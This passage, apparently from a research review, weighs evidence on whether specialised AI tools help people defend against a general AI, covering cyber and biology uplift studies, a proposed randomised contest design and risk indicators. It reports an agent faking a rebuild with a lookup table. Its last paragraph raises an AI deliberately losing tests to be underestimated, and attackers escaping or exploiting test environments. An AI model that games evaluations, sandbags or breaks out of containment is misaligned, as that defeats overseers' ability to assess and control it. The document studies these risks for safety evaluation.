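A few studies also test the AI alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 novices, some with general models and some with only the internet, with experts and with the models alone. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without the models and 41% with them, while experts scored 31% and the models alone averaged 41%. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. Novices did improve on the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where they scored 28% with help and the best model alone scored 21%.

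In a trial like this, the general model is the tool, so an AI-only group's score shows how much of the tool's ability people lose when they use it. It doesn't show what a general AI would gain from a specialised system, though it is easy to misread that way.

In cybersecurity, researchers at RAND followed a test of people using AI with an AI-only test. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people three chains of hacking tasks and let half of them use general models from 2025. The effect on completing a chain was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder chains. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent running newer models. It solved each one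 in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Because the second test used better models and also removed most of the human involvement, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the difference.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test at the same event. Autonomous agents and students with an AI assistant attempted the same 17 new challenges. The best agent cost $96 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Students often limited their assistant by giving it poor instructions or too little context.

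All of these studies treat general AI as the tool. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of people and general models using specialised tools. Eleven experts and a range of models ran ProteinMPNN, which proposes sequences for a protein of a given shape. The experts and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 0.86 out of 1. When they had to interpret AlphaFold 3's output to pick the best designs, the experts scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.92. But neither the experts nor the models attempted the tasks without the tools, so the study can't show which group gained more from them.

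*AI for Biologists* (2026) offers a hint about the AI's gain. It reports that tools built from the specialised genomics model AlphaGenome outperformed general agents, and attributes this partly to how well the developers had packaged the model for agents to use. None of these studies has all four groups.

### A contest between people and a general AI

Researchers could avoid having to choose a scale by recording who wins. In a closed simulation, a team of people would defend a company's network against a general AI. For each contest, the researchers would choose at random whether to give a specialised tool, such as a vulnerability scanner, to neither side, one side or both. The table gives each view's prediction for how often the attacker wins, compared with contests in which neither side has the tool.

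| Who has the tool | If the tool is irrelevant | If it is harmful | If it is protective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the defenders | The same | Less often | Less often |
| Only the attacker | The same | Much more often | The same or more often |
| Both | The same | More often | Less often |
| Both, but defenders get it a month earlier | The same | More often | Much less often |

The contests in which both sides have the tool are the most important, because the harmful and protective views differ on who would win them. The contests in which only the attacker has it test for substitution, since an AI that already has the skill would win no more often with the tool. Kokotajlo would probably expect the results in the "irrelevant" column for a strong enough attacker, though he allowed that people might benefit from tools reserved for them. Drexler's argument depends most on the last row.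 To test Barak and Edelman's view, researchers would also need contests in which the attacker is a team of people with AI help. If long-term planning adds as little as Barak and Edelman think, the general AI shouldn't do much better than that team.

The researchers would still have to decide what counts as winning. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents running the same model attacked and defended in 23 matches. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The defenders' lead stopped being statistically significant when they also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. For loss of control, researchers should probably judge the outcome by whether the attacker still holds something important at the end, and whether people can get it back.

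### How close existing contests come

In the final of an American cyber-defence competition in April 2026, security veterans attacked the networks of ten student teams and one team of up to 32 Claude agents. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the agents came seventh of 11. This reversed the roles in the proposed contest, with AI defending and people attacking, although the attackers also used AI. Anthropic reports that Claude came 10th of 28 in a regional qualifier in 2025, but the attackers had gone easier on it than on the students, so the two results are weak evidence about progress.

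In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 software and IT workers each played 40 rounds defending a small simulated network against an AI that had learned to attack by trial and error. But the attacker was far from a general AI, and participants chose which of two versions of the game to join. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) covers 134 simulated attacks, some against human operators and some against specialised agents. One agent lost the least to the attacker but used the most resources on defensive actions, while people were best at avoiding false alarms. This suggests that people working with such an agent might do better than either alone, which the contest could test.

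The experiment closest to the proposed design involved no people. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an AI attacker against the same networks with and without AI defenders. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when there were no defenders and none against the best defence. On a simulated company network, the defenders cut the number of captured machines by only 45%.

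The researchers also tested a small model specialised for security. On the simpler networks, it defended as well as the general model Claude Opus 4.6 but captured nothing as an attacker. Such a tool could help defenders without helping a general AI attack. On the company network, however, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus but still lost 11 of 13 machines, partly because it never changed the stolen passwords and locked itself out. Most of the researchers work for the company whose model they tested, so an independent replication would be valuable.

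General models now attack well enough to be tested against defenders who respond. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But no person or AI was there to respond to the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI could test this by adding such a team to the simulation, with and without specialised tools.

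That would be expensive, mainly because of the defenders' time. Researchers would need about 110 contests for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, the rise from 60% to 77% in the earlier model's difference form. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that length and price, testing four arrangements with eight defenders on each team would require about $74,000 for the AI and over 50,000 hours of work from the defenders. Detecting the ratio form's smaller change, from 67% to 60%, would take about 800 contests for each arrangement.

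### What to watch outside the laboratory

Some evidence will come from ordinary use of AI, without any experiment.

| Indicator | Suggests lower risk | Suggests higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised systems' lead over general models | Long lead while no dangerous AI exists | Lead that remains once one does, in systems it can get |
| Share of flaws repaired before anyone exploits them | Rising | Falling |
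| Head start in each field | Longer than the defensive work takes | Shorter than the work takes |
| Whether people still improve AI's output | People with tools beat AI alone | People add nothing or make it worse |

The first indicator changes direction once a dangerous AI exists. One way to track the lead is to measure how much it costs to have a general model rebuild the specialised one. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a tool's training data, the paper describing it and 12 hours on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 5 built a version of ProteinMPNN that scored on average 9.5% higher than the original on the one measure tested. Attempts to rebuild this tool cost about $19 each. None of the agents rebuilt RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to, but it had made a lookup table of known proteins. So the lead that matters may already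 be gone for ProteinMPNN, at least where the training data is public.

The best figures on repairs come from an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency. TechInformed reports that AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Given the PHP case, the indicator should count repaired machines as well as repaired flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

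The head start needs to be measured separately for each field, because a software patch may take days and a vaccine stockpile takes much longer. In cybersecurity, it looks short. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Criminals would presumably take longer than OpenAI to catch up.

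Hacking competitions give some idea of whether people still add anything. At NeuroGrid in November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best team with AI solved 32. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that by 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams in another contest from the same organiser used agents. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the better ones may simply have adopted it first. Neither contest tested AI working alone, which is the most important comparison for this indicator.

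### What no present experiment can show

A general AI that outperforms humans would also outperform every system that researchers can test today. Results also go out of date quickly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that rapid change in AI puts a hard limit on how much such measurements can help assess risk. For example, when the results of RAND's hacking trial came out in May 2026, agents available in April could already solve all its challenges.

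Researchers could repeat the same contest with each new model and look for a trend, but trends in AI ability have been unreliable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete from 8 months to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate means an 8-fold increase and the second a 34-fold one. The next two models beat both trends. On Zero Energy, success rates stayed at zero until one model succeeded every time.

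The effect of a tool is even harder to extrapolate, because it can change sign. The earlier model shows how, using the difference form and the same scores for people (10 without the tool and 60 with it):

| AI's own level | AI's chance, no tool | AI's chance, both have it | Effect of the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 77% | 27 points worse for people |
| 40 | 77% | 77% | None |
| 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 points better for people |
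| 200 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Almost none |

Researchers who tested only the weakest AI would conclude that the tool was dangerous. Tests that stopped at level 100 would suggest that the tool becomes more protective as the AI gets stronger, but it makes little difference against a much stronger AI.

It might be better to track how much preparation time defenders need to win half their contests. This measure stays informative even after the attacker starts winning every contest that begins without preparation. If a shared scanner cut the time needed from 30 days to 10, people could compare those 10 days with the head start they expect. If the time needed grew steadily with each new model, they would have some warning. If no amount of preparation were enough, that would be strong evidence that specialised AI can't protect people, at least by that route.

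A contest on one network can't show what happens when the AI is free to choose another method, such as a pathogen. An AI with hidden aims might also lose on purpose so that people underestimate it. Contests with stronger attackers would tell us more about a dangerous general AI, but they are also less safe to run, because a stronger attacker is harder to keep inside the simulation. On Zero Energy, the models exploited a router that AISI had misconfigured, and METR has documented agents breaking out of a test into another company's systems.
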